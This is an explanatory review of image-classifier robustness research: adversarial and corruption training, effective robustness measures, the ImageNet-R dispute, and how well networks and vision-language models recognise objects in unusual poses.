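Training ResNet-50, a medium-sized network that researchers often use as a baseline, on $L_2$ noise raised its accuracy against unforeseen attacks by 12.3 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 20 points. The gain was uneven, with accuracy at 39.7 per cent under the JPEG attack and 0.3 per cent under the coloured polygons. The two large modern networks did better without any training on attacks. DINOv2, which did best of all, learned from a very large collection of images before it was trained to classify.

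Data augmentation gave mixed results. In the 2019 tests, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering ordinary accuracy. In 2023, AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, reached a UA2 of only 1.8 per cent. The undefended network scored 1.0 in that comparison, not 1.6. Augmentation worked better when added to worst-case training. On CIFAR-10, an augmentation method called PixMix raised an $L_\infty$-trained classifier's UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 per cent and its ordinary accuracy from 89.3 to 91.4 per cent.

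### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues looked for a property of the network that would make robustness carry over from the trained set $S$ to a larger, unknown set $T$. They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns the list into a label. The variation of $h$ over a set of alterations $N$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image, averaged over images:

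$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2.$$

They prove that the extra risk under $T$ is at most a constant times the variation over $T$:

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le c\, V(h, T).$$

Both sets contain the unaltered image $x$, so the worst loss in $S$ is at least the loss on $x$. The worst loss in $T$ therefore exceeds the worst loss in $S$ by no more than it exceeds the loss on $x$. If the features of two images are a distance $d$ apart, their losses differ by at most $c\,d$, where $c$ depends on how steeply the final stage and the loss function can change. The features of any image in $T$ are no further from those of $x$ than the greatest feature distance between two images in $T$, so the worst loss in $T$ exceeds the worst loss in $S$ by at most $c$ times that greatest distance.

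The trainer can compute $V(h,S)$, but can't compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some function $s$ satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ and becomes small when its input does. They prove that such a function exists for linear feature extractors when the alterations are bounded pixel noise. For neural networks they have only measurements, in which a linear function of $V(h,S)$ with a fairly small slope bounded $V(h,T)$ across 315 saved networks for each type of training noise. The assumption fails if training used no alterations, because $S$ then contains only $x$ and $V(h,S)$ is zero for every network, however large $V(h,T)$ is.

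Variation regularisation adds the variation over $S$ to the objective of worst-case training:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the usual worst-case loss. The right-hand term requires another search at each step, for the pair of altered images whose features are furthest apart. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

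Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18. In their hardest test, the attacker could choose, for each image, among the noise used in training, stronger $L_\infty$ noise, stronger $L_2$ noise, spatial warping and recolouring.

| Trained on | $\lambda$ | Ordinary accuracy | Under the trained noise | Under the worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ noise | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
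| $L_\infty$ noise | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| $L_2$ noise | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| $L_2$ noise | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |

Accuracy under the trained noise hardly changed, so a test on that noise alone would not have revealed the difference. The largest gain was against warping, where accuracy for the $L_2$-trained network rose from 0.8 to 34.4 per cent. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 to 10 points here and by up to 13 in a larger network. Some loss is to be expected, because a network that gives every image the same features has zero variation but can't tell a chair from a traffic sign. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty smooths the boundary between classes and so prevents the network from fitting some images well.

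Ordinary accuracy fell less when they combined the penalty with perceptual adversarial training, which searches for the worst image within a limit on how different it would look to a person. With the narrower of two limits, ordinary accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, while accuracy under the worst of four attacks rose from 2.1 to 24.9 per cent. In their 2023 revision, Kang and colleagues tried the same combination on 100 ImageNet classes. UA2 was 22.6 per cent for the best classifier trained on bounded noise, 26.2 for perceptual training alone and 29.5 with the penalty added.

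Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that the assumption about $s$ is unproven for neural networks. Every $T$ in these experiments is a set of programmed alterations, so evidence about unmodified photographs has to come from tests on them.

### How to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues assembled that evidence in 2020 by testing 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, a testbed about a hundred times larger than earlier ones. Of these classifiers, 78 were standard and 86 used a method meant to improve robustness. Most of the rest were trained on far more data than the usual training set contains. Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, and the others included 38 image corruptions at various strengths, adversarial noise and photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

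A more accurate classifier also tends to be more accurate under a shift. Earlier work usually reported accuracy on the shifted test alone, which can make any improvement in accuracy look like an improvement in robustness. Taori and colleagues give an example of two models:

| | Standard test | Shifted test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 14 |

Model B scores one point higher than model A on the shifted test, but its accuracy falls almost three times as much from the unshifted test. Taori and colleagues want to call model A more robust.

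To do this, they first work out how a classifier with a given ordinary accuracy usually performs under the shift. They plot the 78 standard models' accuracy on the shifted test against their accuracy on the standard test. When both accuracies are transformed by $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives a baseline function $\beta$, where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. On ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, the line accounts for practically all the differences in shifted accuracy between the standard models ($r^2 = 1.00$).

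With $\mathrm{acc}_1$ for accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ for accuracy on the shifted one, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose standard models with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy usually score 70 per cent on the shifted test, and those with 90 per cent usually score 81. Model A then has $\rho = 75 - 70 = +5$ points, and model B has $\rho = 76 - 81 = -5$.

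A training method can raise $\rho$ and still be useless, because it may lower ordinary accuracy so much that accuracy under the shift falls as well. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying the method to $f$, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

If model B were produced by applying some method to model A, $\tau$ would be +1 point even though $\rho$ had fallen. A useful method has to make both positive.

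### What the 204 models showed

Almost none of the robustness methods did this on new photographs. A few versions of ResNet-50 from the testbed show the pattern on ImageNetV2:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Average under corruptions | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
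| Simulated fog | 71.8 | 37.9 | −0.8 |
| Worst-case $L_\infty$ noise | 62.4 | 32.4 | +0.5 |

DeepAugment with AugMix gained almost 17 points under artificial corruptions, but on ImageNetV2 it was no better than a standard model of the same ordinary accuracy. (The standard models themselves lie up to about a point above or below the line, so differences of this size mean little.)

Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was $r = 0.24$, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none. For adversarial noise, it was $r = -0.05$. On ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed in varied scenes, the correlations were 0.06 for corruptions and −0.19 for adversarial noise.

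Robustness to some individual corruptions correlated more strongly with robustness to natural variations than the average over all corruptions did. For one version of the brightness corruption, the correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on changes of brightness had a $\rho$ of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, so training on the corruption did not make the model more robust there.

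Ordinary accuracy can distort such a comparison, as earlier work on video shows. Gu and colleagues found a correlation near 0.95 between a classifier's stability across video frames and its accuracy under changes of colour and brightness. Taori and colleagues later found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. Taori's group attributes the difference partly to its better-cleaned video data and partly to ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores and which Gu and colleagues did not fully take into account. One network in the testbed had trained on changes of colour saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1 point when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but it fell by 18 points over neighbouring video frames, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

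More training data sometimes helped a little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had a $\rho$ of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, and one trained on 300 million images had −0.2. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues also trained on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and on fewer classes. Both changes affected accuracy but not effective robustness.

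Video frames were an exception to the general result. For each clip, testers take a central frame and the frames within ten places on either side, which look nearly identical to a person, and count the classifier as correct only if it gets every one of them right. Classifiers trained on worst-case pixel noise had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points on one set of clips and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes in many pixels, much as the training images did. But the average $\tau$ for ResNet-50 was −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. The classifiers trained on noise lost less accuracy between frames, but their accuracy on the central frames was so much lower that they still did worse on the full test than classifiers without that training.

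### The dispute over ImageNet-R

The other exception is ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and origami. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced it together with DeepAugment. It counts as a natural shift because nobody altered existing images to make it. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.

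Hendrycks and colleagues compared ways of training a ResNet-50, and also a larger network, on this set:

| Method | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Ten times more labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| Worst-case $L_\infty$ noise | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
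| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

The figures are percentages of images labelled wrongly, and the photographs come from the same 200 classes as the renditions. Worst-case training produced the smallest gap but the most errors on renditions, so the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness. The row for DeepAugment with AugMix is the most informative because its error on photographs is almost the same as that of ordinary training, so accuracy on photographs can't explain its 10.7-point improvement on renditions.

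Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts, a hypothesis they attribute to an early version of the paper by Taori and colleagues. They connect the gain to texture bias, the tendency of image classifiers to rely on surface texture more than on shape. Augmentations that scramble texture should make a network rely on it less, which should help it classify images such as a knitted dog, which has the shape of a dog and the texture of a jumper.

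Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their testbed and got nearly the same number. For DeepAugment with AugMix, $\rho$ was 10.2 points on a ResNet-50 and 11.2 on a larger network. The two teams agree about the measurement but differ over how far it generalises. Taori and colleagues point out that the same method gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Other methods also did well on ImageNet-R in their tests. One network trained on worst-case noise had a $\rho$ of 22.7 points and, unlike the noise-trained ResNet-50 in the table, a positive $\tau$ of 5.7.

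Networks trained on very large collections did best, with a $\rho$ of up to 29.1 points. But a billion Instagram images probably include many paintings and toys, so renditions may not have been a shift for those networks. Both teams raise this problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected a thousand naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 simulated corruptions that includes several kinds of blur, also helped on these. They conclude that simulated corruptions are a reasonable stand-in for real ones. However, those methods included larger networks and extra data, which also raise ordinary accuracy, and this may explain some of the improvement. Blur can also be described by a formula, so the result shows that simulated blur prepares a network for real blur, but not that it prepares one for natural shifts in general.

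Their other two test sets support the narrower claim. One has Google Street View pictures of shop fronts. A classifier trained on North American shops had an error of 27.2 per cent on new pictures from North America and 56.7 per cent on pictures from France. AugMix reduced the French figure to 55.4, while DeepAugment and style transfer, which repaints training images as artworks, raised it to about 59. The augmentations did not change the architecture or shop design in the training images, and both are different in France.

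In the other set, of clothing photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the size of the garment, how much of it was blocked from view, the viewpoint and the zoom. The average score fell from 77.6 in the usual setting to 55.1 in the changed ones. The augmentations raised the score in the changed settings by at most 2.2 points, and none raised it more than it raised the score in the usual setting. They conclude that no method they evaluated consistently improves robustness.

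ImageNet-R is also a less pure test of style than the argument about texture suggests. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies changes to images gradually, points out that the renditions often differ from photographs in shape and perspective too. A cartoon dog may have a huge head or be drawn from an angle that photographers seldom use. So an improvement on ImageNet-R does not show which of these differences the network has learned to handle.

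The choice of ImageNetV2 as the main natural test is open to a similar objection. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work that attributed much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to statistical bias in how its makers selected the images. Correcting for the bias reduced the drop from 11–14 points to 3.6. If that is right, ImageNetV2 leaves less room for any method to show a benefit.

### Tests since 2025

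Recent work has not settled the disagreement, partly because much of it compares scores without separating out ordinary accuracy. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) studies semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. It finds a high correlation between networks' scores on simulated corruptions and their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The paper concludes that developers do not need to collect photographs of such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same analysis in almost the same words, so the two count as one finding.

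*SemSegBench & DetecBench* also compared the corruptions one at a time, and found a strong correlation with the ACDC scores for simulated snow but only a weak one for simulated fog and brightness. A correlation between scores doesn't establish that robustness carries over, because a better network will usually score higher on both tests whether or not it is more robust. Taori and colleagues raised the same objection to the earlier result on video.

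*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares several augmentation methods with ordinary training, testing each on corruptions, adversarial noise and changes of image domain. Every method that sometimes produces images very close to the original did better overall than ordinary training. StyleAug, which never produces such images, gave no gain. This condition is useful for choosing an augmentation, but overall scores can include gains in ordinary accuracy.

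Generated images have also been used for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data. *CNS-Bench* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of its own altered images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. This improved accuracy on a shifted set of real images, with no significant decline on ImageNet. The same paper found that the ranking of classifiers can change with the strength of a corruption, so an average across strengths can hide which classifier is better at a given strength.

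*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, at matched levels of ordinary accuracy. Some were fine-tuned from an existing network, some were trained from scratch and some were trained to imitate another network. The methods ranked differently on natural shifts than on simulated corruptions. The paper does not explain this difference and notes that it rests on one training run each for the fine-tuned network and the one trained from scratch.

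The differences on natural shifts were small. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had mislabelled them, fine-tuning led by 2.5 to 3.8 points in three runs, with an uncertainty of about 2.6 points either way. On ImageNetV2 it led by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Corruption scores can also depend on the stage of training. In the same paper, one network went from 64.5 to 70.7 per cent on ImageNet-C by finishing its training schedule, with no change in the structure that the paper was studying. The result agrees with Taori and colleagues that scores on artificial corruptions are a weak guide to natural shifts, but it comes from one study with few runs.

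### How training on one change can hurt under another

A small made-up example shows how training can help under one shift and do harm under another. Suppose that a classifier has to decide whether an image shows a cat ($y = 1$) or a dog ($y = -1$), each equally likely. It receives only two numbers, which we can call texture and shape:

$$x_{\text{texture}} = y + n_1, \qquad x_{\text{shape}} = y + n_2.$$

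Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number points towards the right answer but is sometimes misleading.

Since the two are equally reliable, the best classifier adds them and predicts "cat" if the sum is positive. For a cat, the sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the classifier is wrong only when noise puts the sum more than $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ standard deviations below its mean. That happens 7.9 per cent of the time, so accuracy is 92.1 per cent.

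Now suppose the trainer foresees that texture may lose its signal, so that $x_{\text{texture}}$ becomes pure noise. In worst-case training, the trainer assumes this happens whenever it would reduce accuracy. Any weight on texture then only adds noise, so the best classifier uses the sign of $x_{\text{shape}}$ alone. Its accuracy is 84.1 per cent, the chance that noise of standard deviation 1 moves $x_{\text{shape}}$ less than one unit in the harmful direction. The ordinary classifier still adds the noisy texture to the shape and gets 76.0 per cent.

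| Classifier | No change | Texture loses its signal | Shape loses its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: equal weights | 92.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Worst-case trained: shape only | 84.1 | 84.1 | 50.0 |
| Compromise: half weight on texture | 91.0 | 81.4 | 67.3 |

The trained classifier is 8.1 points more accurate than the ordinary one under the shift that the trainer foresaw, and 8.0 points less accurate when nothing changes. If shape loses its signal instead, the trained classifier has no other signal to use and performs at chance, while the ordinary classifier still gets 76.0 per cent. The relative robustness $\tau$ of the same training is therefore +8.1 points under the foreseen shift and −26.0 under the other.

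Real networks use thousands of overlapping features, and nobody can list which of them a natural shift will make unreliable, but the example fits the evidence. DeepAugment and AugMix disturb texture, and both helped on ImageNet-R, whose renditions also change texture. French shop fronts differ in architecture, which neither method alters, and on them AugMix lowered the error by only 1.3 points while DeepAugment raised it. The compromise classifier, which gives texture half the weight of shape, resembles one trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Compared with the ordinary classifier, it loses about one point when nothing changes, gains 5.4 points when texture fails, and does worse when shape fails.

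A signal that was reliable in training but then disappears is close to a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but not afterwards. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that shifts involving spurious correlations were significantly harder for models than the other shifts it tested, even when several of those were combined. Without a spurious correlation, some augmentation methods did better than large pretrained models. The main tests used simple drawn shapes and photographs of celebrities, so the results may differ on more varied images.

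Finally, suppose the trainer foresees that either texture or shape may fail, but not both at once. Among classifiers that take a weighted sum of the two numbers, the one that does best under the worse of the two failures weights them equally, as the ordinary classifier does. It scores 76.0 per cent whichever one fails. Training on more variations therefore doesn't always make a classifier more robust. To improve on 76.0, the classifier would need a third source of information about the animal.

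## How well do models recognise objects from unfamiliar viewpoints?

A new viewpoint changes an object's outline in the image and the part of its surface that the camera sees, so a classifier can lose evidence from shape and texture at the same time. Viewpoint is the camera's direction relative to the object, and pose is the object's orientation relative to the camera. Walking round a chair and turning the chair produce the same view, apart from the background and the light. Researchers usually turn the object, because a computer can render a three-dimensional model in any pose while keeping everything else fixed.

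In 2018 a standard classifier failed to recognise objects in almost every randomly chosen pose. By 2024 one family of commercial models named rotated objects about as well as people did. In 2026 the strongest models still did badly on tasks that required working out how several views fit together.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about a hundred three-dimensional models of objects from ImageNet's classes and kept the 30 of highest quality, of which 20 were vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. They rendered each object against plain grey and tested Inception-v3, a widely used network that labels 77 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, on the images. To check the renderings, they first used 36 ordinary views of each object. Inception-v3 labelled 83 per cent of these correctly, so the artificial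 look of the images can't explain its later mistakes.

An object's pose consists of three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and three position coordinates. Alcorn and colleagues drew the angles at random from the full circle, and the position at random from those that kept the object's centre in the picture. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in only 3.09 per cent of poses. Changing the light made little difference, with a median gap of 2.29 points between an object's best and worst lighting.

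That 3 per cent reflects distance as well as rotation. Many of the random positions were far from the camera, which made the object small, and the network's correct answers clustered at short distances. But small rotations also caused errors. Turning a correctly labelled object by about 10 degrees in yaw, 8 in pitch or 9 in roll was sometimes enough to make the network mislabel it.

The mistakes were varied, with the 30 objects together receiving 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. AlexNet, an older network, also misclassified 99.9 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 per cent. Even YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them and was trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5 per cent.

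To see whether training could help, Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the ImageNet training images. The retrained network still generalised poorly to other objects of the same classes. They suggest that training on many more three-dimensional object models might help, but suspect that future systems will need a better built-in representation of three-dimensional structure.

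### ObjectNet and what remained after correction

Photographs are a better guide to the poses that models encounter in use. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Paid online workers used a mobile app to photograph household objects in many combinations of background, rotation and viewpoint. As with ImageNet-UA, the variation stays unforeseen by agreement, because the licence forbids fine-tuning on the images. Leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

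Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that part of this drop came from the test itself. His impression, without counting the objects, was that an ImageNet photograph often shows one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a cluttered scene with only one correct label. He drew a box round the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images from the shared categories, then tested six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole images. For bananas, it rose from 26.9 to 70.3 per cent.

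The gain over the published results was smaller, about 10 to 15 points, because Borji's scores on whole images were lower than those of ObjectNet's makers, whose code he did not have. He estimated that using boxes with the original code might raise scores by as much as 30 points, which would still leave a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet.

Borji also found images with wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. He found others that people can hardly identify because a hand covers most of the object, the light is dim, or the only clue is the writing on a packet. He gave examples of these problems but did not count them, so how much of the remaining gap they explain is unknown.

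Viewpoint cannot account for the whole remaining gap either, because ObjectNet also changes backgrounds and kinds of object. A box also gives the network the object's location, which a model in ordinary use has to find itself. The newest of Borji's six networks dates from 2019, so his 15-point figure applies to models from before the very large training sets.

### Larger networks and more data

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks. They rendered 17 objects on three backgrounds each and rotated them about each of three axes in 2-degree steps, which gave 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright were the baseline, and the rest formed the test set, ObjectPose. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled over 90 per cent of the upright images of each object, so the objects themselves were easy to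 recognise.

Every network lost accuracy on the unusual poses. The average drop was 29.5 points and the largest was 45.5. A version of EfficientNet-L2 had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. It has 480 million parameters and was trained on 300 million images in addition to ImageNet. Abbas and Deny call very large networks trained on very large datasets "quite robust to unusual poses". Networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million images had low accuracy as a group.

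More data did not help on its own. EfficientNet-B7 trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2 but is smaller, with 66 million parameters, and it did about as well as many networks trained on far fewer images. SWAG, which trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags as labels, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Several versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, trained on 400 million examples but did worse than other networks with that much data. They were the only networks in this group with no further training on ImageNet's categories.

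All the networks were weakest when an object was rotated 90 degrees out of the image plane, so that a different side faced the camera. At that angle, even EfficientNet-L2 mistook a tank for a shield, and a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. Some errors were reasonable, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when a hammerhead's head was hidden. Abbas and Deny thought a person would avoid others, such as mistaking a bicycle for a unicycle.

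EfficientNet-L2 and smaller models in the same family were trained on rotated images, and they performed very well when the whole image was rotated, including the background. They did less well when only the object was rotated against an upright background, and worst when it was rotated out of the image plane. Training on rotated images therefore gave only part of the robustness needed to recognise objects from new viewpoints.

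Abbas and Deny also rotated objects about all three axes at once and made them smaller. EfficientNet-L2 then scored 75 per cent, and the drops ran from 24.5 to 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted most of the results. If a network is right with probability $p_R$ on rotated objects and $p_S$ on small ones, then

$$p_{RS} = p_R \, p_S.$$

If rotation and small size affect accuracy independently, a network that recognises 90 per cent of rotated objects and 80 per cent of small ones should recognise 72 per cent of objects that are both. Each further change multiplies accuracy by another factor below 1, so a network that handles each change fairly well alone can still fail when several occur together.

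Accuracy fell less on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested networks on 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos in which people walk round everyday objects, and on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same categories. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower on the CO3D frames, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on them as on the photographs. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because people walking round an object seldom film it from below or upside down.

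### People and models on the same images

Abbas and Deny had judged by eye which errors a person would avoid. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by giving people and models the same images. They rendered three-dimensional models of 51 kinds of object, each upright and in 180 random rotations, and had EfficientNet-L2 label the rotated versions. For each object, they kept one rotated image that it labelled correctly and one that it labelled wrongly. It never failed on six of the objects, so the final set had 51 upright images, 51 correctly labelled rotated images and 45 wrongly labelled ones.

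Twenty-four people chose between two labels for each image, the right one and a plausible wrong one that EfficientNet-L2 had ranked highly, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Each person saw every object in only one pose, first briefly and later with no time limit. The brief view lasted 40 milliseconds for half the people and 150 milliseconds for the other half, followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares. With no time limit, people took 2 seconds on average.

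The models tested were five networks trained only to classify images (SWAG, BEiT, ConvNext, SWIN and ViT) and seven vision-language models. Six of the vision-language models take an image and a text question and answer in text. The seventh, SigLIP, scores how well an image matches a label.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
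| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Rotation made no difference to people with unlimited viewing time, but the classifiers lost over 30 points. The classifiers still scored between 91 and 100 per cent on the same objects tilted by 10 degrees, so the pose, not the rendering, caused the drop. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which was possible partly because answers outside the two options counted as wrong.

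Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model to match people, with Gemini 1.5 Pro just behind. With 96 rotated images, the difference between 97.7 and 98.9 per cent is about one image. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the two Gemini models may have trained on more images or on more rotated objects. Their training data may even have included these particular objects, since the three-dimensional models of them were public on the internet. Google has published too little about the training data for outsiders to check.

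The choice of images also lowered the classifiers' scores. EfficientNet-L2 had already misclassified almost half of the rotated images, and neural networks tend to make the same mistakes. The five classifiers averaged 80.0 per cent on the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly and 54.2 per cent on the others. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet-L2's failure rate on random poses at 14.5 per cent. If it had misclassified only that proportion of the rotated images, the five classifiers would have averaged roughly 76 per cent instead of 67. Even after this rough correction, they are more than 20 points behind people, who scored nearly 100 per cent on both groups of images.

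### What the effect of viewing time suggests

At 40 milliseconds people scored 69.8 per cent on rotated objects, close to the classifiers' 67.1 per cent. At 150 milliseconds they scored 88.4 per cent. The flickering squares are meant to interrupt processing in the brain, so the result suggests that recognising a rotated object takes a step that needs more than 40 milliseconds and starts to work within about 150. The classifiers have no such step and perform the same fixed sequence of calculations for every image.

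Ollikka and colleagues list several possible explanations for the gain by 150 milliseconds. The brain may be gathering more evidence from a noisy signal. Signals may also be looping back within the visual system, which seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds. Loops between vision and other regions, including those that move the eyes, may contribute too, but they probably start too late to explain the gain. The experiment varied the time available and not the mechanism, so it cannot show which of these contributed.

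The comparison with unlimited time is also less controlled than the one between 40 and 150 milliseconds. People with no time limit had already seen each image, and they saw the two labels beside it, whereas after a brief view the labels appeared only once the image had gone. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier view to matter little, because the task was so easy. The labels could matter more, since someone deciding whether an odd shape is a stretcher or a matchstick can check the image for each.

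Similar scores do not mean that hurried people and classifiers see in the same way. To compare their errors, Ollikka and colleagues measured how often two viewers were both right or both wrong on the same image, and subtracted the agreement that chance would produce. If viewers $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, independent answers would agree with probability

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j).$$

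With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the observed agreement, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two viewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree on 58 per cent of images by chance. $\kappa$ is 0 at that level of agreement and 1 at full agreement. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people shown the images for 40 milliseconds. For example, all the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, while most people recognised it, and the networks recognised a jellyfish that most people got wrong. Ollikka and colleagues think that people who see an image so briefly rely on overall structure and the networks on detail, but they haven't tested this by changing one without the other.

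The results also don't prove that a machine needs extra processing time to recognise rotated objects. The two Gemini models equalled people or came close, but it is unknown whether they did so by a process like the one people use or because their training included more rotated objects.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 tests models on comparing views or reasoning about rotation, which is harder than choosing an object's name. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. GPT-5.4 did best overall.

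| Task | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 100 |
| Find a named view, such as the back | 75.9 | 100 |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Was it less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Choose the exact angle | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Pick the view that a given turn would produce | 37.5 | 87.2 |

Guessing would score 33.3 per cent on the questions about the size of the turn and on those about 90 degrees. People also found exact angles hard, but they confused neighbouring angles such as 30 and 45 degrees. Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely and found that between 91.8 and 100 per cent of the models' answers about exact angles were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The share stayed as high when they removed the images.

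The same three models contained more information about rotation than their answers showed. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' internal numbers just before the answer. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the classifier beat the models' own answers about small, medium and large turns by 17 to 19 points.

Models also struggle with rotated letters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), they had to decide whether two images showed the same character when one was rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. GPT-5.2 found 53.4 per cent of the true matches in a printed alphabet and 70.2 per cent in handwritten scripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 78.6 and 55.1 per cent. Both rarely matched different characters. Models also did much better with photographs than with sketches, which suggests that they match familiar content more than geometry. In *Readable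 Yet Unpredictable* (2026), models could recognise a rotated image when shown one, but could not predict from the original what the rotated version would look like.

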